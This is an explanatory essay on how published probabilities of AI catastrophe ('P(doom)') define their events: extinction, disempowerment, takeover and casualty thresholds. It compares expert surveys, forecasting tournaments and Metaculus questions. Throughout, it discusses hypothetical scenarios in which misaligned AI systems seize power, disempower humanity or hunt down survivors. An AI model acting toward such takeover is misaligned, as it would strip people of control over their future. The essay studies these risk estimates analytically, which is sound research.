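# How published probabilities of AI doom count outcomes that many humans survive

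## What a probability of AI catastrophe has to specify

People who study or build artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will end in disaster, informally called P(doom). In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, published estimates of 22%, 20% and 46% for three versions of the question. A newspaper headline the following week gave his figure as 50%, close to the largest of the three.

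The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and, increasingly, AI risk. Tyler was not writing about AI in particular. He complained that people had always overestimated p(doom), citing the Doomsday Clock and a figure of 0.5 from the astronomer Martin Rees. AI researchers later adopted the phrase as shorthand, and newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Most of the public first encountered it in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that questions about p(doom) rose the next day. By October, the economics writer Harford (2026) had called the term "suddenly mainstream" in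 *The problem with P(doom)*.

P(doom) has never had an agreed meaning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability that AI causes human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook-style survey, uses a wider definition, in which doom generally includes extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation. It also reports that there is no standard method for estimating the probability. The meaning of the related term "x-risk", short for existential risk, varies too. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says at the start that he will use it only for extinction by AI, which is narrower than its technical sense.

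King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argued for dropping the term because people who use it talk past each other. A commenter on the post gave a hypothetical example. Alice puts her P(doom) at 90% because she thinks humans will very probably lose power to AI, though she does not particularly expect AIs to kill everyone. Bob expects the same things but answers 5% because he takes doom to mean everyone dying. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob puts the probability of disempowerment at 5%, when he puts it at 95% and accepts it as a consequence of building AI. They cannot tell from each other's numbers that they agree on the forecast and disagree about whether building AI is worth losing power.

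### The five parts of a usable forecast

A forecaster who wants others to be able to use a probability of AI catastrophe has to state the event, its cause, the deadline, the assumptions behind the forecast, and whose belief the probability represents.

The most important thing to specify here is which event the probability refers to. Someone who expects AI to kill 99.999% of humanity and keep the remaining 80,000 or so people alive can truthfully say that the probability of extinction is almost zero. The value of reducing the risk also depends on the event. Gowers estimates that cutting the probability by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, which assumes an event that kills all of the more than eight billion people alive. If the event were a takeover in which nobody dies, the same reduction would save no lives, though it might prevent other harms.

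"From AI" is a loose description of a cause. It could mean that an AI system attacks people in pursuit of a goal its makers never intended, or that a terrorist uses an obedient system to design a pathogen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates four starting points: systems with goals of their own, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competitors who deploy too early. A forecaster may have only one of these in mind. In October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom, for scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays some causal role, a description that covers all four. King adds that many people also use P(doom) for nuclear war and climate change that don't involve AI.

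People use the same expression with different deadlines. King lists "within 5-10 years" and "within 80-200 years" as two of its meanings, and mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means "ever". Deadlines can also change in retelling. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later describes it as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030, which shortens ten years to about four.

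A probability of catastrophe also has to specify its assumptions. Many doom figures are conditional probabilities, which means they give the chance of doom assuming that somebody builds very powerful AI. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50% in October 2026 on the assumption that someone creates artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Someone who shares that 50% but sees only a 40% chance of superintelligence this century would have an unconditional figure for the century of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. That figure would be higher if they also see risk from weaker systems, and lower if they think the disaster might come only after 2100. They could accurately report either the conditional or the unconditional figure as their view. Forecasters also differ on whether they assume that governments and companies will try hard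 to prevent the disaster, and they seldom say which they assume.

A probability of AI catastrophe has to specify more than whose belief it is, because one person can hold two numbers. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, gave more than 50% as his own independent impression and 10% to 20% after taking everything into account, including what other people think. For a group, the reader also needs to know how the answers were combined into one number. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order of size, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 72%, the median is 5%, but the 72% answer raises the mean to 18%.

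Hubinger's sentence meets this standard fairly well. He specifies the death of all humans within a decade and says the view is personal. He does not say whether "AI" includes a human attacker armed with AI. He also names no condition, so the natural reading is that his figure already allows for the chance that nobody builds a dangerous enough system within the decade.

### Terms for power and terms for death

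Some of the usual terms describe who holds power and others describe who is alive.

*Loss of control* is the loosest of the first kind. It means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them, whether briefly or permanently. An *AI takeover* goes much further. In a takeover, misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from those people wanted them to have) gain effectively all power, and people may or may not die in the process. *Disempowerment* means that humans lose the ability to steer their collective future while some or all of them remain alive. It can happen suddenly, through a takeover, or gradually.

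Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. Humanity must lose its meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back, so handing decisions to machines does not count while people can still revise the arrangement. By their definition, a disempowered humanity could still be numerous, healthy and rich. A society would find it hard to apply this test to itself, because failing to recover its influence for fifty years does not prove that it never will.

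*Human extinction* in the strict sense means that no humans are left. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a disaster that kills billions is therefore not extinction if anyone survives, and that even a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct. Some forecasting questions also count a population under 5,000 as extinction. A *global catastrophe*, which need not be permanent, is a disaster whose death toll exceeds the *casualty threshold* that a question sets, most often 10% of humanity within five years.

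*Existential catastrophe* spans both groups. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and extinction is only one way for that to happen. Philosophers disagree about which futures in which humans survive also qualify. Sienicki and Sienicki define the existential event E as at least one of three endpoints: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment.

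Because the endpoints can overlap, adding their three probabilities can overstate the probability of E. If each probability is 10%, the probability of E is between 10%, if all three endpoints always occur together, and 30%, if no two ever do. Combining figures that have different deadlines or conditions requires further assumptions.

A second piece of their arithmetic shows how a forecaster can miss the quiet outcomes. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI. Then

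P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

Suppose a forecaster gives the catastrophe a 20% chance of happening and a 25% chance of becoming existential if it does. The first term is then 5%. If the forecaster also sees a 10% chance that people permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe, the total is 15%. (These numbers are illustrative; the paper doesn't estimate any of them.) Someone who asks first about a catastrophe and then about its aftermath will record only the 5%.

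### Six test outcomes

Definitions are easier to compare on fixed cases. Six will do for most of the published figures:

- **A.** Everyone dies after an AI takeover.
- **B.** AIs take over, 70% of people die, and the survivors never regain control.
- **C.** AIs take over without bloodshed. Humans keep Earth and grow richer, but never regain control or settle space.
- **D.** Humans lose influence gradually, with no attack and no mass death.
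- **E.** An AI-caused disaster kills 15% of people within a year. Humans keep control and rebuild.
- **F.** An AI-caused accident or attack kills thousands of people or costs over $100 billion, and humans keep control.

With today's population, B means close to six billion deaths and about two and a half billion survivors. E means more than a billion deaths, which is worse than any disaster in recorded history. The table sorts the six outcomes by term, assuming the deaths in A and B come within five years.

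| Outcome | Loss of control | AI takeover | Disempowerment | Global catastrophe (10% dead) | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no, nobody is left | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | no | disputed |
| D | yes | arguable | yes | no | no | disputed, and only if permanent |
| E | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
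| F | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The terms differ in kind as well as severity, so a column doesn't always contain the one to its right. Outcome C is a takeover without mass death, E is a mass-death event without a takeover, and a forecaster could think either one far likelier than the other. B counts under nearly every heading except extinction, so a person who expects B and a person who expects A will agree on most questions but completely disagree about whether humanity dies out.

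Two cells in the row for D are judgement calls. Whether a gradual loss of influence amounts to a takeover depends on where the influence went. If it went to AI systems with goals of their own, the result may look much like C, reached more slowly. If it went to institutions that nobody really controls, "takeover" seems the wrong word. D also doesn't specify whether people could ever reverse the loss, which determines whether it is existential under Sienicki and Sienicki's strict test.

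F has a "no" in every column, but a question with a low enough casualty threshold would still include it, and an event on that scale is much easier to bring about than any of the other five. The list also omits extinction without a takeover, which would happen if a group of people used AI to make a pathogen that killed everyone. Some forecasters include that case in their probability of extinction from AI, and others leave it out.

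## Death tolls that separate catastrophe from extinction

Many forecasting questions define an AI disaster by the number of people it kills. The organisers choose a casualty threshold, usually add a period in which the deaths must occur, and require that AI be the cause. Forecasters then give the probability that the toll will pass the threshold before some date, without having to consider who holds power afterwards.

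The thresholds in use range from fifty deaths to the death of every human. Based on today's population of about 8.3 billion, they classify the six test outcomes as follows.

| Threshold | Deaths needed today | Counts | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 50, or none if the damage is large enough | A, B, E, F | C, D |
| One million deaths | 1 million | A, B, E | C, D, F |
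| 10% of humanity within five years | about 830 million | A, B, E | C, D, F |
| One billion deaths | 1 billion | A, B, E | C, D, F |
| 95% of humanity | about 7.9 billion | A | B, C, D, E, F |
| Population under 5,000 | all but 5,000 people | A | B, C, D, E, F |
| Nobody left | everyone | A | B, C, D, E, F |

Three of the rows are identical because none of the test outcomes kills between a few thousand people and a billion. An AI-designed pathogen that killed 20 million people would exceed the threshold of a million deaths but fall far short of both 10% of humanity and a billion deaths. A fixed death toll also becomes a smaller share of humanity as the population grows. A billion deaths would have been about 15% of humanity in 2008 and would be about 12% now.

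### Fifty deaths and a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the most recent figures for both a very low threshold and a high one. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

Panel members estimated the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Forecasters mostly expected the event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and after that from military systems. A single airliner crash could meet the threshold, so the 62% is closer to a forecast of a bad industrial accident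 than to what people usually mean by doom.

The same panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of "the people alive at the start" of a five-year period. The institute asked for estimates conditional on how fast AI progresses. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

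For 2050, experts on one panel gave a probability of 62% at the low death-toll threshold and between 1% and 5% at the high one. That is at least a twelvefold drop, larger than the fivefold difference between slow and rapid AI progress.

Forecasters disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first. On that view, a disaster that kills fifty people makes one that kills 800 million less likely, so a forecaster can consistently give the first a high probability and the second a tiny one.

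### A "catastrophic" level that need not involve deaths

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a threshold for catastrophe that an event can pass by killing people or in other ways. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only the kinds they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

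MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the full scale. The catastrophic level includes more than a million deaths or an "existential threat to humanity". It also includes financial losses of $100 billion or more, "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", and a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy". The researchers told the experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so any one of these was enough for a catastrophic rating.

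The experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm from AI misalignment was 9% if organisations and governments make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. That was eight percentage points lower than under business as usual, which implies a business-as-usual figure of about 17%. A reader can't tell how much of the 17% stands for a million deaths and how much for the loss of a democracy or a large financial loss. The figure for false and misleading information, 12.8% under business as usual, suggests that non-lethal harms matter a lot, because the experts who gave points to that category were presumably thinking more of a collapse of public trust than of a million deaths.

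All six test outcomes could count if they happened by 2030. A, B and E count because of their death tolls. C and D could count as a collapse of democracy or a permanent loss of rights. F counts if it costs over $100 billion, but drops one level if it kills thousands of people and costs less. The money threshold may also be easier to reach than it looks, since the question covers harm over five years and doesn't require a single event, so losses of $20 billion a year would add up to $100 billion. The threshold was $10 billion in pilot tests, but the researchers raised it because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

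Saeri and colleagues admit that the harms they placed on one level may not be equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million, and think settling the scale would require a separate study. They also warn against comparing their numbers with forecasting tournaments, which use a threshold of about 800 million deaths.

In 2022, the median AI expert in one tournament gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi experts' figure for misalignment alone was 17%, almost fifty times as high. The different death-toll thresholds probably explain most of the gap, but not all of it. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up. They also note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do.

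News coverage can easily leave out the definition of "catastrophic". The University of Queensland's press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) begins its account of the results with a probability of at least 10% for "catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next 5 years" and doesn't list what counts as catastrophic until several paragraphs later.

### A million, a billion and everyone in 2008

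Researchers in this field were already asking about several death tolls at once in 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll of people at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford that July. For each of various disasters, participants gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100.

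For the total killed by superintelligent AI, the medians were 10%, 5% and 5%. The last two, for a billion deaths and for extinction, are the same. Taken literally, this means the participants thought a superintelligent AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everybody. They didn't think this about other disasters. For nuclear war the medians were 30%, 10% and 1%, and for the worst natural pandemic they were 60%, 5% and 0.05%.

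The poll is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a box blank because they thought the probability was zero. If so, the true medians would be lower. People at a conference on global catastrophe are also more likely than most to take the risk of one seriously. The poll is better evidence that respondents saw the danger as close to all or nothing.

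The AI question covered only superintelligent AI, so a disaster in which terrorists used a weaker system to design a virus would have counted as an engineered pandemic.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a much larger effort. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced it to the public. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dozens of questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on particular risks. They worked through four stages, first refining their own forecasts and then arguing in teams, and the organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others.

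The tournament had separate questions for catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. For extinction, participants gave the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". With today's population, AI would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave fewer than 5,000 alive.

In an account written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Each ratio in the table is the extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure.

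| By | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | AI experts: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Whether nuclear war or AI ranks as the greater danger depends on the death toll used as the threshold. The superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe. But they put the probability of extinction from nuclear war by then at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. Someone using these forecasts to prevent the most likely billion-death disaster could therefore focus on nuclear war, while someone using them to prevent extinction could focus on AI.

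*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a reason for the reversal. People in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, and even a very bad pandemic might miss an isolated tribe, but an AI could deliberately hunt down the survivors. Many tournament teams doubted that it would, Hadshar reports, arguing that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little from the great effort of killing them. One team pointed out that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand, twice the threshold. Another compared them to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat to it.

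These arguments concern whether the last few thousand people would survive. They are weak evidence about whether AI will take power, since an AI could ignore villages in the highlands of Papua New Guinea and still control the rest of the world. A forecaster could accept all of these arguments and expect an AI takeover, yet put the probability of extinction at 0.1%.

It is hard to say how much to trust these numbers. There were few AI experts, and the organisers had recruited many of the tournament's experts from the same community. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and few people in either group changed their minds. Later results haven't settled who was right. The Forecasting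 Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

The organisers looked for the better forecasters by measuring how well participants predicted each other's answers. They paid for these predictions on questions about dates after 2030, because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. This may show that the better forecasters were less worried, or that superforecasters know one another well, since their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters.

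### The chance that a catastrophe becomes an extinction

A person who forecasts both events has also implied a third number, the probability of extinction given that an AI catastrophe happens:

P(extinction given catastrophe) = P(extinction) ÷ P(catastrophe).

The division works only if every extinction is also a catastrophe, which is true for extinction by 2100. A population that lost less than 10% in every five-year period from now on would still be well over a billion in 2100, so humanity could not fall below 5,000 by then without crossing the catastrophe threshold in at least one five-year period.

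The superforecasters gave a 2.13% probability to an AI catastrophe and 0.38% to extinction from AI, which is about 18% of the catastrophe figure. The AI experts gave 12% and 3%, a ratio of 25%. On these figures, if AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the chance that more than 5,000 people survive is about 82% according to the superforecasters and 75% according to the experts.

Both percentages are only rough guides, because they divide one group median by another. The person with the middle answer on catastrophe may not be the person with the middle answer on extinction. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

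| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 10% | 1% | 10% |

The median probability is 2% for catastrophe and 0.9% for extinction, and dividing the second by the first gives 45%. None of the three has a ratio close to that, and the median of their individual ratios is 10%.

The better method is to calculate each person's ratio and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the 2026 panel for a different question, the share of all catastrophic risk that comes from AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median of the experts' shares was 67%. Dividing the median probability of an AI catastrophe (10%) by the median for a catastrophe from any cause (15%) also gives 67%, but this one match doesn't show that dividing medians worked for the 2022 extinction figures.

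The ratio also depends heavily on the date and the forecasters. The superforecasters' ratio rises from 1% for 2030 to 18% for 2100. They may have expected any early disaster to involve AI too weak to cause extinction, though probabilities as small as one in a million are also more sensitive to rounding, guesswork, and whether the question asks for odds or percentages. Among the people who best predicted the other participants' answers, the 2100 ratio was only 5% for superforecasters and 8% for AI experts. Tournament participants seem to have thought extinction much less likely than not, even after a catastrophe, but the exact percentage is best treated as unknown.

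Astral Codex Ten lists three ways in which AI could kill a great many people but not all of them. Humans might fight a war against AI and win. AI might cause a disaster without being capable enough to kill everyone, for instance by helping terrorists build a bioweapon. Or AI might defeat humanity and let some people live. The first two end much like E, and the last ends like B. The tournament's figures put all three in the gap between catastrophe and extinction, so the ratio doesn't show how likely each one is.

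### The 95% threshold on Metaculus

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has a set of questions about population declines of at least 10% or 95%. The earliest, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, posted by the user Tamay in October 2018, asks about a fall of that size in any five-year period, from any cause. In August 2025, the median of 398 forecasters was 35%. On two related questions in mid-2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happens, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would cut the population by 95% or more.

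The 30% is useful because each of the 329 forecasters estimated the conditional probability directly, so nobody has to divide one median by another. It is higher than either tournament ratio, but the death toll it requires is also lower. If AI killed 95% of humanity, about 415 million people would still be alive, more than the population of the United States.

Multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives about 9% (0.35 × 0.25) for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 2.6% (0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30) for one that kills nearly everyone. These products are rough because the values come from different dates and different people answered each question, which can make Metaculus forecasts on the same topic inconsistent. Still, 2.6% is close to the 2% that 76 Metaculus forecasters gave the tournament's stricter version of the question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*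 (lbiii, 2024).

In September 2023, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the creator of the series, put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6.16% and of "near extinction" at 3.39%, which implies that 55% of AI catastrophes would kill almost everyone. Those figures gave more weight to forecasters with better records, so the later fall to 30% may not mean that anyone changed their mind. The post's definition of near extinction required the population to fall by 10% within five years and by 95% within 25, so most of the deaths could come after the first five years.

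Even the 10% questions measure different things. The 2026 panel's question counts deaths, while the Metaculus question is about the size of the population, which births can replenish. About 130 million babies are born every year. If an AI disaster killed 12% of humanity over five years and births continued as usual, the population would fall by only about 8%. That would meet the panel's threshold but not the Metaculus one.

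### What a death toll cannot register

C and D don't appear on the scale. A forecaster who was certain that AI would take over without killing anyone, and that nothing else would go wrong, could correctly answer 0% to every question from fifty deaths to extinction. Anyone who read those answers as a forecast that humans will stay in charge would be misled. The Delphi study's catastrophic level is an exception only because it also counts harms other than deaths.

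A five-year window also excludes slow declines. Astral Codex Ten notes that Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, yet perhaps neither would count, because the deaths were spread over decades. If humanity shrank by just under 10% every five years from now until 2100, fewer than two billion people would be left, but no catastrophe would have occurred under the 10% definition.

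E has the opposite problem, because it counts as a catastrophe although humanity recovers. B also counts, and its loss of control is permanent. A forecaster who gives 5% to a 10%-death catastrophe may be thinking only of E or only of B, so readers can't tell whether the 5% includes a permanent loss unless the forecaster says which.

Counting deaths still has a good defence. A forecast is most useful when people can check it later, and statisticians can estimate how many people died in a disaster. Forecasters who disagree about a death toll also at least know what they disagree about. Disempowerment is harder to check because nobody can confirm that a society has lost its influence for good. Researchers who try to include such harms have to decide how many deaths they equal, and Saeri and colleagues openly wonder what that number would be for the systematic suppression of voters.

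The defence is strongest for the low thresholds. By 2050 it should be fairly clear whether AI caused an event that killed 50 people, and forecasters who were wrong will have to admit it. This benefit almost disappears for extinction. Nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it happened, and humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03, which is hardly evidence at all.

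People can also agree on a death toll but disagree about whether AI caused it. The Metaculus series covers catastrophes "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)", according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post. If an AI warning system mistook a flock of birds for missiles and a president who trusted it started a nuclear war, reasonable judges could call this an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one. The 2026 panel split on the same issue. Some members thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine, while others regarded nuclear war and pandemics as large risks in their own right.

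## Survey questions that join extinction with disempowerment

Outcomes C and D are not counted in a death toll, so a researcher who wants forecasters to consider them has to ask about power. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, combines death and power in one question when it asks AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5%, which may be the most quoted number in the debate about P(doom).

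Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains the long phrase in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She wanted to include scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if some people are still alive. She acknowledges that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of the 5% stands for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. She therefore warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead readers.

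### What the phrase leaves to the respondent

The "human extinction" part of the question is easy to interpret. It includes Outcome A and also an AI-designed pathogen that kills everyone, even if no AI ever takes power.

The word "permanent" rules out E and F, because humans keep control in both. It also makes D hard to judge, since the respondent has to guess whether people could ever regain their influence.

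The phrase "of the human species" is ambiguous when a few people hold all the power. A dictator who used obedient AI systems to rule the world forever would disempower almost everyone, but a literal reader could object that the species is still in charge because the dictator is human. Other readers would count this case as disempowerment without hesitation.

The hardest word to interpret is "similarly". If it applies only to "permanent", the disempowerment only has to be severe by ordinary standards. If it also applies to "severe", the disempowerment has to be about as severe as extinction, and the respondent has to decide what to compare. Humanity has no power in either extinction or C, so the two are equally severe by that measure. But C is far less harmful to people, because most of us would much rather live on, and grow richer, under rulers we can't remove than die. Someone who cares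 mainly about the distant future might still consider the two similarly severe, since the humans in C never settle space.

Here is how a careful respondent could treat the three survivable takeovers and declines:

| Outcome | If "severe" means loss of power | If "severe" means harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| B: 70% die and the survivors never regain control | counts | almost certainly counts |
| C: bloodless takeover, humans grow richer | counts | doesn't count |
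| D: gradual loss of influence, no mass death | counts if nobody can reverse it | probably doesn't count |

Suppose two researchers both give A and B a combined probability of 1%, and C and a permanent D a combined 9%. Both can follow the instructions and still give different answers, because the one who thinks of severity as lost power will answer 10% and the one who thinks of it as harm will answer 1%.

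### The survey of 2,778 authors

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. In October 2023, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part.

The researchers wrote three versions of the question and gave each respondent one at random. The general version asked about "future AI advances causing" the outcome. The control version asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The 100-year version added a time limit to the general one. In a separate question, the researchers asked everyone how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity in the long run. The worst answer option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

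| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The 1,321 answers to the general version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, which was higher because a minority gave very high answers. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as the average chance AI researchers gave.

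The 9% mean is surprisingly low. An outcome as bad as extinction ought to count as extremely bad, and respondents answered the "extremely bad" question on the assumption that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both features should push its mean above the 16.2% of the general version. The answer format may explain some of the gap, since respondents had to divide 100% among five kinds of impact, from extremely good to extremely bad. Some may also have counted a future like C as disempowerment in one question but rated it only somewhat bad, or even good, in the other.

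In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that the medians were close and suggest that most people who chose "extremely bad" were therefore imagining extinction or something like permanent disempowerment. That seems plausible for the typical respondent, but it doesn't show how the 5% divides between extinction and disempowerment. They also cite a 2019 survey by other researchers, in which 524 authors from two of the same conferences gave "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" a median of only 2%.

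Other critics say the question inflates the danger, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* blamed its framing. Another worry is that people who fear AI are more likely to answer surveys about it. AI Impacts has a good answer to at least part of this concern. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. A small group of activists can't have produced the headline result, though nobody knows how the other 85% of invited researchers would have answered.

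### A narrower event with a higher answer

If humans lose control of AI and this causes their extinction, then AI advances have caused their extinction. But AI advances could also cause extinction without a loss of control, for example if a terrorist used an AI that does exactly as it's told. The control version of the question therefore covers only some of the cases that the general version covers, and a coherent person can't give it a higher probability. Yet the median answer was 10% for the control version and 5% for the general version, and the mean was also higher for the control version.

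Luck in the random assignment is an unlikely explanation. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, was 23 points for the general version and 26 for the control version. The standard error of the difference between the two means is then

√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

The actual difference, 3.2 points, is about 2.7 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap that big in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The control version also had the higher mean in 2022, 20.5% compared with 15.7%, though the groups were much smaller.

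So the wording probably did raise the answers. One possible reason is that machines nobody can control are easier to picture than "future AI advances", and people often rate a vivid scenario as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Another is that some respondents may have misread the control version as a conditional question about how likely extinction or disempowerment would be if humans couldn't control advanced AI, in which case a high answer would be coherent.

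The median doubled from 5% in the general version to 10% in the control version because the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was four percentage points higher, at 51% instead of 47%. That small difference was enough to cross the halfway mark that determines the median. The median jumped so far because people like round numbers, so the answers cluster at 5% and 10%, with few in between.

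These results show that a few words about the cause can move the group's answer in the wrong direction, and by more than a real difference in the event would justify. They don't show that any researcher held contradictory beliefs, because nobody saw both versions. They also don't show which of the two medians is closer to the truth.

### The 2024 wave and newer surveys

These figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were slow to appear. In July 2025, the forum user AlexChalk asked for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Three months later, her FAQ still described them as coming soon. Researchers still use the 2023 numbers. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, ends its history of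 the series with the 2023 wave, and lists framing, selection bias and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys in general.

Opinion may have changed a lot since then. In 2023, about 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ too much to measure a change, but the results are a good reason not to present 5% as what AI researchers think today.

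### Fifty-nine safety leaders and what they meant

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and other existential risk work, polled attendees in February. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

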